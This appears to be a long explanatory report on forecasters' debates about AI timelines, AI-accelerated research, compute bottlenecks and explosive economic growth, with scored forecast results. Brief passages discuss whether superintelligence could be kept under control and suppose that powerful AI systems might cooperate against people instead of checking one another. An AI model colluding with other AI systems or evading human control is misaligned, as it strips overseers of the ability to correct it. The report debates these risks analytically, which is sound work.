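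Cotra thought AI research could accelerate without such transfer. She compared the AI she expected to a grizzly bear, which has an inborn instinct for catching salmon. A company could train an AI directly on coding and AI research until it had similar instincts for that work, even if it remained slow to learn anything else. The AI would also know a great deal about human disciplines from its training data and could keep written notes on what it learned on the job. Kokotajlo largely agreed and thought his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster if it had AI engineers. Cotra thought tenfold was a lot to expect from the first systems that seemed able to do an engineer's job.

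Erdil expected specialised AI to have too many gaps. It might lose track of a long argument, fail to debug complicated code or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe. He was also less sure of the method behind the other two forecasts, which estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies would have it. He gave this method about a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered, and said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra if he had accepted it completely. Much of the gap between 13 and 40 years therefore came from his doubts about the method, and evidence about transfer would have addressed only some of them.

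Kokotajlo then sketched a very fast scenario, and each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 as its stages came true.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: decent play at some games on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
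| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers' productivity has reportedly doubled | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% is by far the largest. He treated AI doing the research as evidence that multiplied the odds of AGI by about 44, while for each of the others it only roughly doubled them. When Cotra questioned this, Erdil explained that he had imagined AI running the whole laboratory. If it could do the research but not the other work, like the grizzly-bear AI that Cotra expected and he didn't, he might raise his estimate only slightly, or not at all.

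In comments added in early 2025, Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter. AI had improved at programming tasks lasting up to a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected a useful agent for booking flights and restaurants to come before AI could do coding tasks of more than an hour. It hadn't, which she regarded as at least some evidence for longer timelines. The order in which these abilities arrived suggests that coding skill transfers poorly to errands, as Narayanan would expect. It also fits Cotra's grizzly bear example, so it doesn't show whether AI research will accelerate.

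Erdil reduced his estimate for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Over dinner, he and Kokotajlo also identified a possible bet. Kokotajlo had many ideas for experiments on AI but couldn't program, and he thought AI would be able to carry out most of them for him within four years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen. Kokotajlo would still design the experiments and interpret the results, so the bet is about engineering. The agents in the shadow evaluations did engineering well, which gives Kokotajlo's prediction some support.

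### Learning from few examples and waiting for results

Toner and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an AI that had automated AI research might still need years to affect other fields. The first is sample efficiency, which is how well an AI system learns a new task from limited data. The AI that books travel had low sample efficiency, and more customers would have helped it learn sooner. The second is serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts can't solve a problem just by thinking, so they have to use the result of one experiment to design the next. More customers or more thinking would do little to speed up that sequence.

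In a drug trial, for example, researchers usually test a drug's safety in a few people, then look for signs that it works, and then compare it with existing treatment in a large group. They need the earlier results to choose the dose and decide whether to continue. If the three stages take one, two and three years, and planning and analysis add another two, an AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the total from eight years to six. If the first two drugs failed and researchers learned from each failure how to design the next, three full rounds would still take 18 years with that AI. An AI that could model the disease well enough to choose the right drug first would need only one round, but testing the drug in patients would still take six years.

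Toner and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the wait: training in simulation, which already works for many robotics tasks, and "self-driving labs", in which machines run experiments automatically in fields such as materials science. They think it is unclear how many fields could use either method. Where neither works, the effects of automating AI research will arrive after a lag, which could give governments time to respond.

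The most detailed argument that AI could overcome the shortage of data is in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. The paper accepts that trained networks transfer poorly. For example, a network trained on chess is no good at Go. But AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn either game, and the transformer, developed for text, also works for images and sound. In the same way, AIs doing research inside a data centre might discover a way of learning that needs much less data, and then use it to learn real jobs.

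Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (pieces of text) as a person processes in a lifetime. Forethought argues that if AI could learn as efficiently as people, collecting enough data would be quick. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras, and within four months an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

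This answers Narayanan's point about unusual cases well, because 1,000 people will meet many more of them than one person. It is much less persuasive about serial experimentation, because none of those people would have seen how a five-year project turned out, and 300 years of recordings from drug researchers would not contain the results of a trial that nobody had run. AlphaZero could play millions of games because it always knew the rules and who had won.

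Forethought also concedes that a shortage of data, for instance on research taste, could significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI might then struggle to understand its own inventions. Models learned about the transformer from many human-written tutorials, discussions and programs, but no such material will exist for a technique that an AI has just discovered. Forethought thinks that producing it would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks.

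### Computing power for experiments

Experiments in AI research run on chips, and Tom Davidson of Forethought has debated with researchers at Epoch AI how much this matters. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without additional hardware. Epoch's researchers objected that such an explosion could last only until computing power became the bottleneck. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

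The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is zero. If AI research is like this, a million extra AI researchers are useless without more chips. With a higher elasticity, they could partly make up for the lack of chips by designing better experiments or stopping bad ones early.

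Davidson uses a standard formula from economics. If K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and the two count equally, the pace of software progress is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a maximum speed for any fixed amount of computing power, however many researchers there are. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when K stays the same.

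| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

Epoch's researchers acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. As an example from another field, they cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. The fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027* would need an elasticity of at least 0.85 if computing power stayed fixed. But the elasticity makes little difference when the amount of thinking increases only tenfold, so forecasters will learn very little about where the limit is from the early stages of automation.

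Davidson gave several reasons for expecting a higher elasticity in AI research than in factories. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and the formula may not hold when the ratio changes by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and a company with millions of fast-thinking AIs might reorganise its research in weeks.

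He also argued that the scarce input is the number of experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic of the explosion could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson answered that the largest runs had grown faster than the total supply of computing power, so the world could run far fewer experiments of that size than ten years earlier, yet progress hadn't slowed. This evidence is useful but not decisive, since the number of researchers also grew in those years and may have made up for the loss.

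Davidson came to think that the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would hold back the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. Even after answering the objection, he gave only a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. In a discussion on Epoch AI's newsletter, one contributor pointed out that everyone accepts that computing power for experiments matters somewhat, and that the question is how much.

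Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Parker Whitfill did not think this settled the matter. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, he and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later called for better evidence, writing that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

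An AI company could test Epoch's objection by setting one, ten, a hundred and a thousand copies of an agent to work on the same research problem with the same computing power. If the results stopped improving at ten copies, that would support the objection, at least for that agent. The company would also have to vary the quality of the agents, because a thousand copies with the same poor judgement might all waste their experiments in the same way.

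### Whether a better researcher needs fewer experiments

The economic estimates that Davidson discussed cover the effect of adding more researchers, but not of having better ones. He cited a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times, slightly more than an unlimited number of ordinary researchers could achieve with an elasticity of 0.71. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that talent can partly replace computing power.

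The question about experiments overlaps here with the one about autonomy. The number of discoveries in a year equals the number of experiments researchers can run divided by the number they need for each discovery. Chips, patients and laboratories limit how many experiments they can run. Fast forecasters expect the number needed for each discovery to fall as AI acquires better research taste, so that the same chips yield more discoveries. Slow forecasters doubt that it will fall far, because they think AI can only acquire such judgement from a great deal of real experience. A reader of Forethought's article on data raised the related objection that an AI must learn quickly from few examples to keep good research taste while the field is changing. On this view, an explosion may be impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people are.

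The shadow evaluations partly support both sides. An agent with better judgement could have learned more from the same computing power, but these agents ran hundreds of experiments without learning to choose better ones.

How far capability can replace experiments also depends on the field. A programmer may work out that an algorithm is faster without running it, and AI researchers can often learn something from a small, cheap model before they train a large one. Doctors testing a drug have no comparable small, fast substitute for a patient. Forecasters could therefore agree that autonomous AI will need far fewer experiments in software and still disagree about medicine. None of the exercises described so far asked them to estimate how many experiments such an AI would still need in each field.

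## Whether institutions and adoption set the pace

A drug that has passed its trials still needs a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it. Slow forecasters expect similar delays throughout the economy. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated how much such delays would matter. They asked whether AI that could do most or all human tasks, including running companies and designing experiments, would bring explosive economic growth.

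Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as the average of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Income per person in the United States grew about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20% a year. Ten years at that rate would raise incomes as much as about 92 years at 2%. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10–20%, with most of that probability on growth near the threshold.

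### The argument for explosive growth

Besiroglu relied on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from new ideas and new ideas come from a growing number of people. He explained it in words. A standard version in symbols is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the productivity that comes from known ideas, and α (between 0 and 1) is the weight of capital. If K and L double and A stays the same, output doubles, as if someone had built a copy of every firm. But twice as many people with twice the resources also find more ideas. Any number of people can use a programming language or a rule of calculus without using it up, so A rises for everyone and output more than doubles.

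With human workers, population growth limits this process. Suppose research effort has to grow by β% for every 1% rise in A to keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. If the population grows by n% a year, A can grow by only (n/β)% a year in the long run. Human populations can't grow by more than a few per cent a year, which is how Besiroglu explains growth of about 2%.

AI removes the limit if firms can build workers the way they build machines. Investment then increases K and L together, so output is proportional to A × K. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and we ignore wear and tear, K grows at a rate proportional to s × A. Better ideas raise the growth rate itself, and the larger economy produces more ideas, so growth keeps accelerating until something else runs short.

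Besiroglu thought growth had sped up this way before, when farming and industry supported larger populations, which found more ideas. He argued that electricity and computers didn't have this effect because they could not fully replace human workers. He also pointed out that several East Asian economies had grown by more than 10% a year. Clancy replied that those countries were catching up with richer ones, and that economists don't usually attribute their growth to a sudden influx of intelligence.

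### Clancy's bottlenecks

Clancy accepted that full automation could produce this feedback but doubted that automation would go far enough, fast enough. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half the tasks instantly and the displaced workers retrain for the other half, progress goes twice as fast, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. If each year machines instead take over 1% of the tasks, but each remaining task needs 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought the twentieth century looked much like this.

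Besiroglu answered that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI never learned to do 25% of tasks. Matching the effect of doubling all human inputs might then take ten times as many digital workers, but he thought companies could build that many. Whether such a rise counts as fast growth depends on how long it takes. At 20% a year, output grows tenfold in about 13 years and a hundredfold in about 25. Over a century, the same increases require growth of only 2.3% and 4.7% a year.

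Besiroglu expected the change to take decades at most, because computing power grows with investment and can partly replace the engineers who used to design each new machine. He said the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown about 100-million-fold, though doubling at that rate gives only about a millionfold. Clancy replied that the increase had not yet made the economy grow any faster, an objection that applies to either figure.

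Clancy's main argument was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI's spread:

- Most work requires someone to act in the physical world. Robots may be hard to build, crops take time to grow, and a robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice.
- In many American states people have to buy new cars through dealers. Builders need planning permission, drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Democracies can change such rules, but slowly.
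- People may go on preferring live concerts, teachers in the room and human judges.
- Some work only helps one side beat another. If rival advertisers or political parties all have excellent AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.

On regulation, Besiroglu argued that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. A system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so governments could restrict it only with surveillance on an unprecedented scale. The possible profits would also give people strong reasons to change the rules or get round them. The falling cost makes it hard to stop people building AI, but it weakens rules on its use much less, since someone who trains a medical AI at home would still need a licence to practise medicine.

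To get around slow tests, Besiroglu suggested launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for one to blow up before designing the next. He said better experimental design and simulations could save more time. Clancy found much of this speculative. He also pointed out that some of Besiroglu's political arguments were circular, since AI can overturn the rules that hold it back only if it has already become very powerful despite them.

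Clancy did not think any one bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He expected some industries to avoid every bottleneck and progress explosively, but their products would become so cheap that they hardly counted in GDP. If half of all workers make things that AI learns to make almost for free, and people don't want many more of those things, the displaced workers can at most double the output of everything else. A decade of explosive growth requires a sixfold increase.

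At the end, Besiroglu thought the evidence justified a probability between 25% and 75%, and Clancy gave no new number. Besiroglu's opening estimate of 65% lies within that range, so his view may not have changed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 he and Ege Erdil gave roughly 50% odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI is developed. Clancy proposed meeting again when GDP per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

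### The Kokotajlo–Narayanan debate

Kokotajlo and Narayanan argued about many of the same obstacles in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), a podcast released that June. They had already met in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), a podcast episode that looked for common ground without trying to force agreement. (The Bankless transcript puts each man's name on the other's words.)

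Both expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the important changes until then happen inside AI companies. He agreed that firms need time to adopt new technology, but thought large numbers of superintelligent AIs could fully automate the economy in about a year rather than twenty.

Kokotajlo based this estimate on the speed at which American factories switched from cars to planes in the Second World War. He said that the best organisations are much faster than ordinary ones, with SpaceX making progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligent AIs might be another three to five times faster than the best people. Narayanan objected that a faster surgeon does little to speed up a hospital, and that the internet made it easy to look up facts without making knowledge work ten times as productive. Kokotajlo answered that his comparison covered the whole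 process, since SpaceX also has to design products, buy equipment and fix its assembly lines. This answers the objection about surgeons fairly well, but the estimate still depends on AI companies getting the kind of full government support that the wartime factories had.

Kokotajlo summed up the disagreement by saying that Narayanan expected superintelligence later than he did and thought it would transform the economy more slowly if it came. Narayanan agreed, and added that on some definitions he doubted superintelligence would ever exist. Kokotajlo's definition only required AI to be slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task, including acting independently. Narayanan asked why such a small advantage would make much difference.

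Kokotajlo compared advanced AI to a million aliens landing on Earth, each a little better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. They would outnumber people in six and a half years. Narayanan replied that people could choose not to let AI multiply and act unsupervised.

This reply relies on his view that people can let AI become more capable without giving it power, such as the right to own wealth or control a factory. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible in principle, but he expected capability and power to go together in practice. He predicted that companies with superintelligence would tell the government that China was about to deploy its own, and that the government would cut regulations for them. He emphasized that this prediction was about politics, not technology.

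Narayanan thought the companies were weaker than that, because many Americans are apprehensive about AI and would resist such a partnership. He also expected most of the control over AI to lie with the hospitals, banks and law firms that use it. He gave the example of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer who sued after losing money because its chatbot gave wrong information. He expected such liability to force companies to find better ways to supervise AI before using it for anything important. A start-up was already selling insurance against chatbot errors.

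Kokotajlo called this a crux. He agreed that companies were right to be cautious in 2025. But if his scenario came true, he expected Narayanan to spend 2028 writing op-eds against handing factories to AI, and the president to shout him down. Narayanan's crux was whether careful companies would lose to careless ones. He thought they wouldn't, because AI can help supervise AI and because removing supervision would bring only small gains in fields such as law and medicine.

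He made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem". This is a big exception, since the fast case begins with AI research. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that AI has to learn from real organisations, unless he meant only that AI could become much better than people at some parts of it.

Kokotajlo still thought it would be practically hopeless to restrain superintelligence once companies had it, and Narayanan still thought the organisations using AI could keep it under control. Both thought timing mattered, however. Narayanan accepted that people would be in a bad position if superintelligence came by the end of 2027 and research on controlling it had not sped up as well. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if people had another 15 years.

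Kokotajlo said he would probably give up and retire around March 2028 in his scenario, when AI companies are already using superintelligence to lobby the government. Narayanan said he would retire even earlier, if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI. His confidence in institutions therefore depends on governments staying out of such a race, which people can check before superintelligence exists. Clancy's charge of circularity has less force against Kokotajlo than against Besiroglu, because companies can lobby and governments can fear China before any AI is very powerful.

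Narayanan worried that *AI 2027* might help cause the race it describes. Kokotajlo said this was his greatest concern about the scenario, but he thought the companies were heading toward a race anyway and that warning people would do more good than harm.

For 2030, Kokotajlo thought that mines, factories and robots would probably form an economy that could keep growing without people, while Narayanan expected a few occupations to change radically and most to automate one task at a time. Narayanan did not expect large-scale job replacement, and thought disruption would reach schools and the arts before the labour market.

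### The first user and the last user

Two months earlier, Cotra and Narayanan had discussed who has to adopt AI before it matters. Cotra thought they were asking different questions, one with a universal quantifier (about every case) and the other with an existential quantifier (about at least one case). AI can replace every job only when even the most cautious hospital or court accepts it, but the first explosive consequences need only one user who isn't cautious.

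An AI company could be that user, since it can apply a new system to its own research without waiting for hospitals to buy it. If companies neglected their products in the meantime, as Cotra feared, outsiders would see little change for years and then a great deal at once. A criminal could be another, since the rules and preferences that slow helpful uses don't stop someone who ignores them.

Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement. He predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies. He thought companies run entirely by AI were decades away and that nobody could usefully plan for them now.

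Cotra makes a strong argument about risk, but it doesn't show that the economy will grow quickly. Growth depends on how much of the economy uses AI, not on when the first or last user adopts it. An AI company could have superhuman researchers while GDP hardly changed, so slow growth would be poor evidence that nothing dangerous was happening. To argue that AI will spread quickly from one company to the whole economy, a fast forecaster needs a further claim, such as Kokotajlo's prediction that governments will remove obstacles.

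To test Narayanan's position on malicious users, Cotra imagined a trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred to put safeguards on the other steps an attacker needs, such as screening DNA orders and checking the buyers. But he could see a case for some kind of pause in AI development if the trial were convincing and a pause would keep that ability from attackers. So he accepted that one dangerous use might justify drastic action long before most people had adopted AI.

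Narayanan's preferred defence also shows that institutions can slow down malicious users, who still have to buy materials from companies that can refuse to sell. For cyberattacks, which may involve no such purchase, he relied on defenders having AI too. He wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems had to defend themselves against one another within seconds. The American defence research agency DARPA ended that contest in 2016. Cotra was less sure that relying on AI for defence would work, because powerful AI systems might cooperate against people instead of keeping each other in check.

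### Why faster AI might bring little upheaval

The superforecasters in the METR pilot expected few extreme events even if AI progress became much faster, and their written reasons help explain why. They were divided over whether faster progress implied AGI at all, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit AGI's effects. The experts, by contrast, generally took a tripling of the pace to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to massively change the world's energy consumption.

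The question specified how fast AI improved but not what it could do at the end, so part of the gap came from forecasters imagining different AI capabilities. The doubts about physical barriers resemble Clancy's, and the expectation that people would intervene resembles Narayanan's. Forecasters who agreed about AGI could still expect slow change for either reason.

Doubling world energy use within a year is also a very demanding test. If energy use rose in step with output, even growth of 20% a year would take nearly four years to double it. A forecaster could therefore expect explosive growth and still give this event a very low probability.

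### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

Karger and colleagues described the AI in more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters, and members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy first based on their own expectations about AI, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

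In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people work today. The scenario doesn't specify how widely people use the AI. On average, economists gave the scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth.

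| Group | 2025–2029, own expectations | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, own expectations | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

No group's median is near 20%, even though the scenario removes most of the obstacles related to autonomy and robots. The summary on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* page gives the economists' reasons. They expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers had, and thought power plants, data centres and robot factories would take years to build. They also expected trade wars and an ageing population to offset some of the gains. The participants with the highest growth forecasts emphasized scientific breakthroughs. Some of them wondered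 whether American GDP would still mean much in such a world, or whether the United States would still exist.

The transition could still be disruptive even if growth were slower than Besiroglu expected. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast was that 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. The medians for superforecasters and AI experts were within about one percentage point of this.

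Economists and AI experts disagreed more about growth when they assumed rapid AI progress. The gap between their median forecasts for the late 2040s grew from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Economists also disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their forecasts for 2025–2029 ran from 2.0% to 3.0% without that assumption and from 2.9% to 4.5% with it.

Karger and colleagues then divided the variance in the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029 the shares were:

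- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about the scenarios

Excluding individual uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement was about AI's effect on the economy and 2% was about how capable AI would become. An earlier analysis by Cunningham, which the team quotes, had concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI and not about economics.

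The result has several weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Respondents who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different kinds of AI, although their written reasons suggest that this was not a large problem. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates.

The calculation also depends on how much the participants expect AI to affect growth. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2.4% without rapid AI progress and 3.3% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their growth forecasts differ by only about 0.4 percentage points. If both thought rapid progress would bring growth of 20%, their forecasts would differ by about seven points. The economists' disagreement about capability contributed little to their disagreement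 about growth partly because few of them expected even very capable AI to transform the economy. Among people who share Besiroglu's view of growth, it could be the main source of disagreement.

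## How the scored forecasts have turned out

Many forecasts about AI made since 2022 have come due. Most were about test scores, and AI usually did at least as well as the forecasters had expected. Growth forecasts for the 2040s can't be scored yet.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, including some on AI, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The organisers published the scores that September and summarised them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

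| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than both groups expected in all four cases, so they probably underestimated it. A single surprise would show less, because a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens. But these four are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because faster improvement in language models explains them all.

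Experts assigned two and a half times as much probability to the AI results as superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that the experts' higher expectations made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

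Slow forecasters could point out that the technologies that disappointed were the ones that need new industrial plants, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public but could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

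The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose long-term views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Accuracy could still be relevant to the dispute over speed, because the long-term questions were about catastrophes and only a few of the 38 scored questions were about AI. A more relevant question will be resolved in 2030, when the organisers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

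### A survey of fast forecasters

The tournament included few people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade. A survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, included many more. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

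| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
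| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were much closer on test scores than the tournament's participants had been, but they had to look only one year ahead, and by then the rapid improvement of language models was well known. Their biggest mistake was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

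People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about how well high benchmark scores predict performance on real work, as the two sides of the joint essay do. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example of people whose timelines differ for this reason.

Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Forecasts for 2026 became outdated even sooner. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from that January, including one about the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. By early March that forecast was clearly too low.

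### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), follows the same people over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes the project's design and first results. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

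Each month the panelists receive a new survey, which takes the typical expert about 44 minutes. For most quantities they give a range as well as a best guess. For example, an expert whose 25th-percentile forecast is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance the true figure will be below 9%. They also explain their answers in writing. Because the panelists stay the same, the organisers can see who changes their mind, and can later check whether the people who were right about 2026 had different views about 2040 from the rest.

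Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Economists, computer scientists and people in industry gave similar answers on average. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

The panel disagreed particularly widely on science. A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to account for more than half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

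AI appears to have met that condition in November 2026, when specialists certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to which Claude had supplied key steps. This counts heavily against the forecasts below 30%. It doesn't refute a 60% forecast, which allowed for success in any year up to 2040, but it came so early that most of the other forecasts were probably too cautious about the date.

The panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had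 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

The same survey included a more practical test of autonomy, which was when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, and superforecasters gave it the same chance by the end of 2033. Both groups gave it only a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

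The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel returned to the long-term outlook in April and May 2026. The exercise defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

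These dates sound earlier than they are because they assume that AGI comes before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance that it would come by 2065. Someone with these views would give AGI a 40% chance of coming by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. That is more than twenty years after the *AI 2027* group's November 2025 medians for strong AGI, although the two definitions differ.

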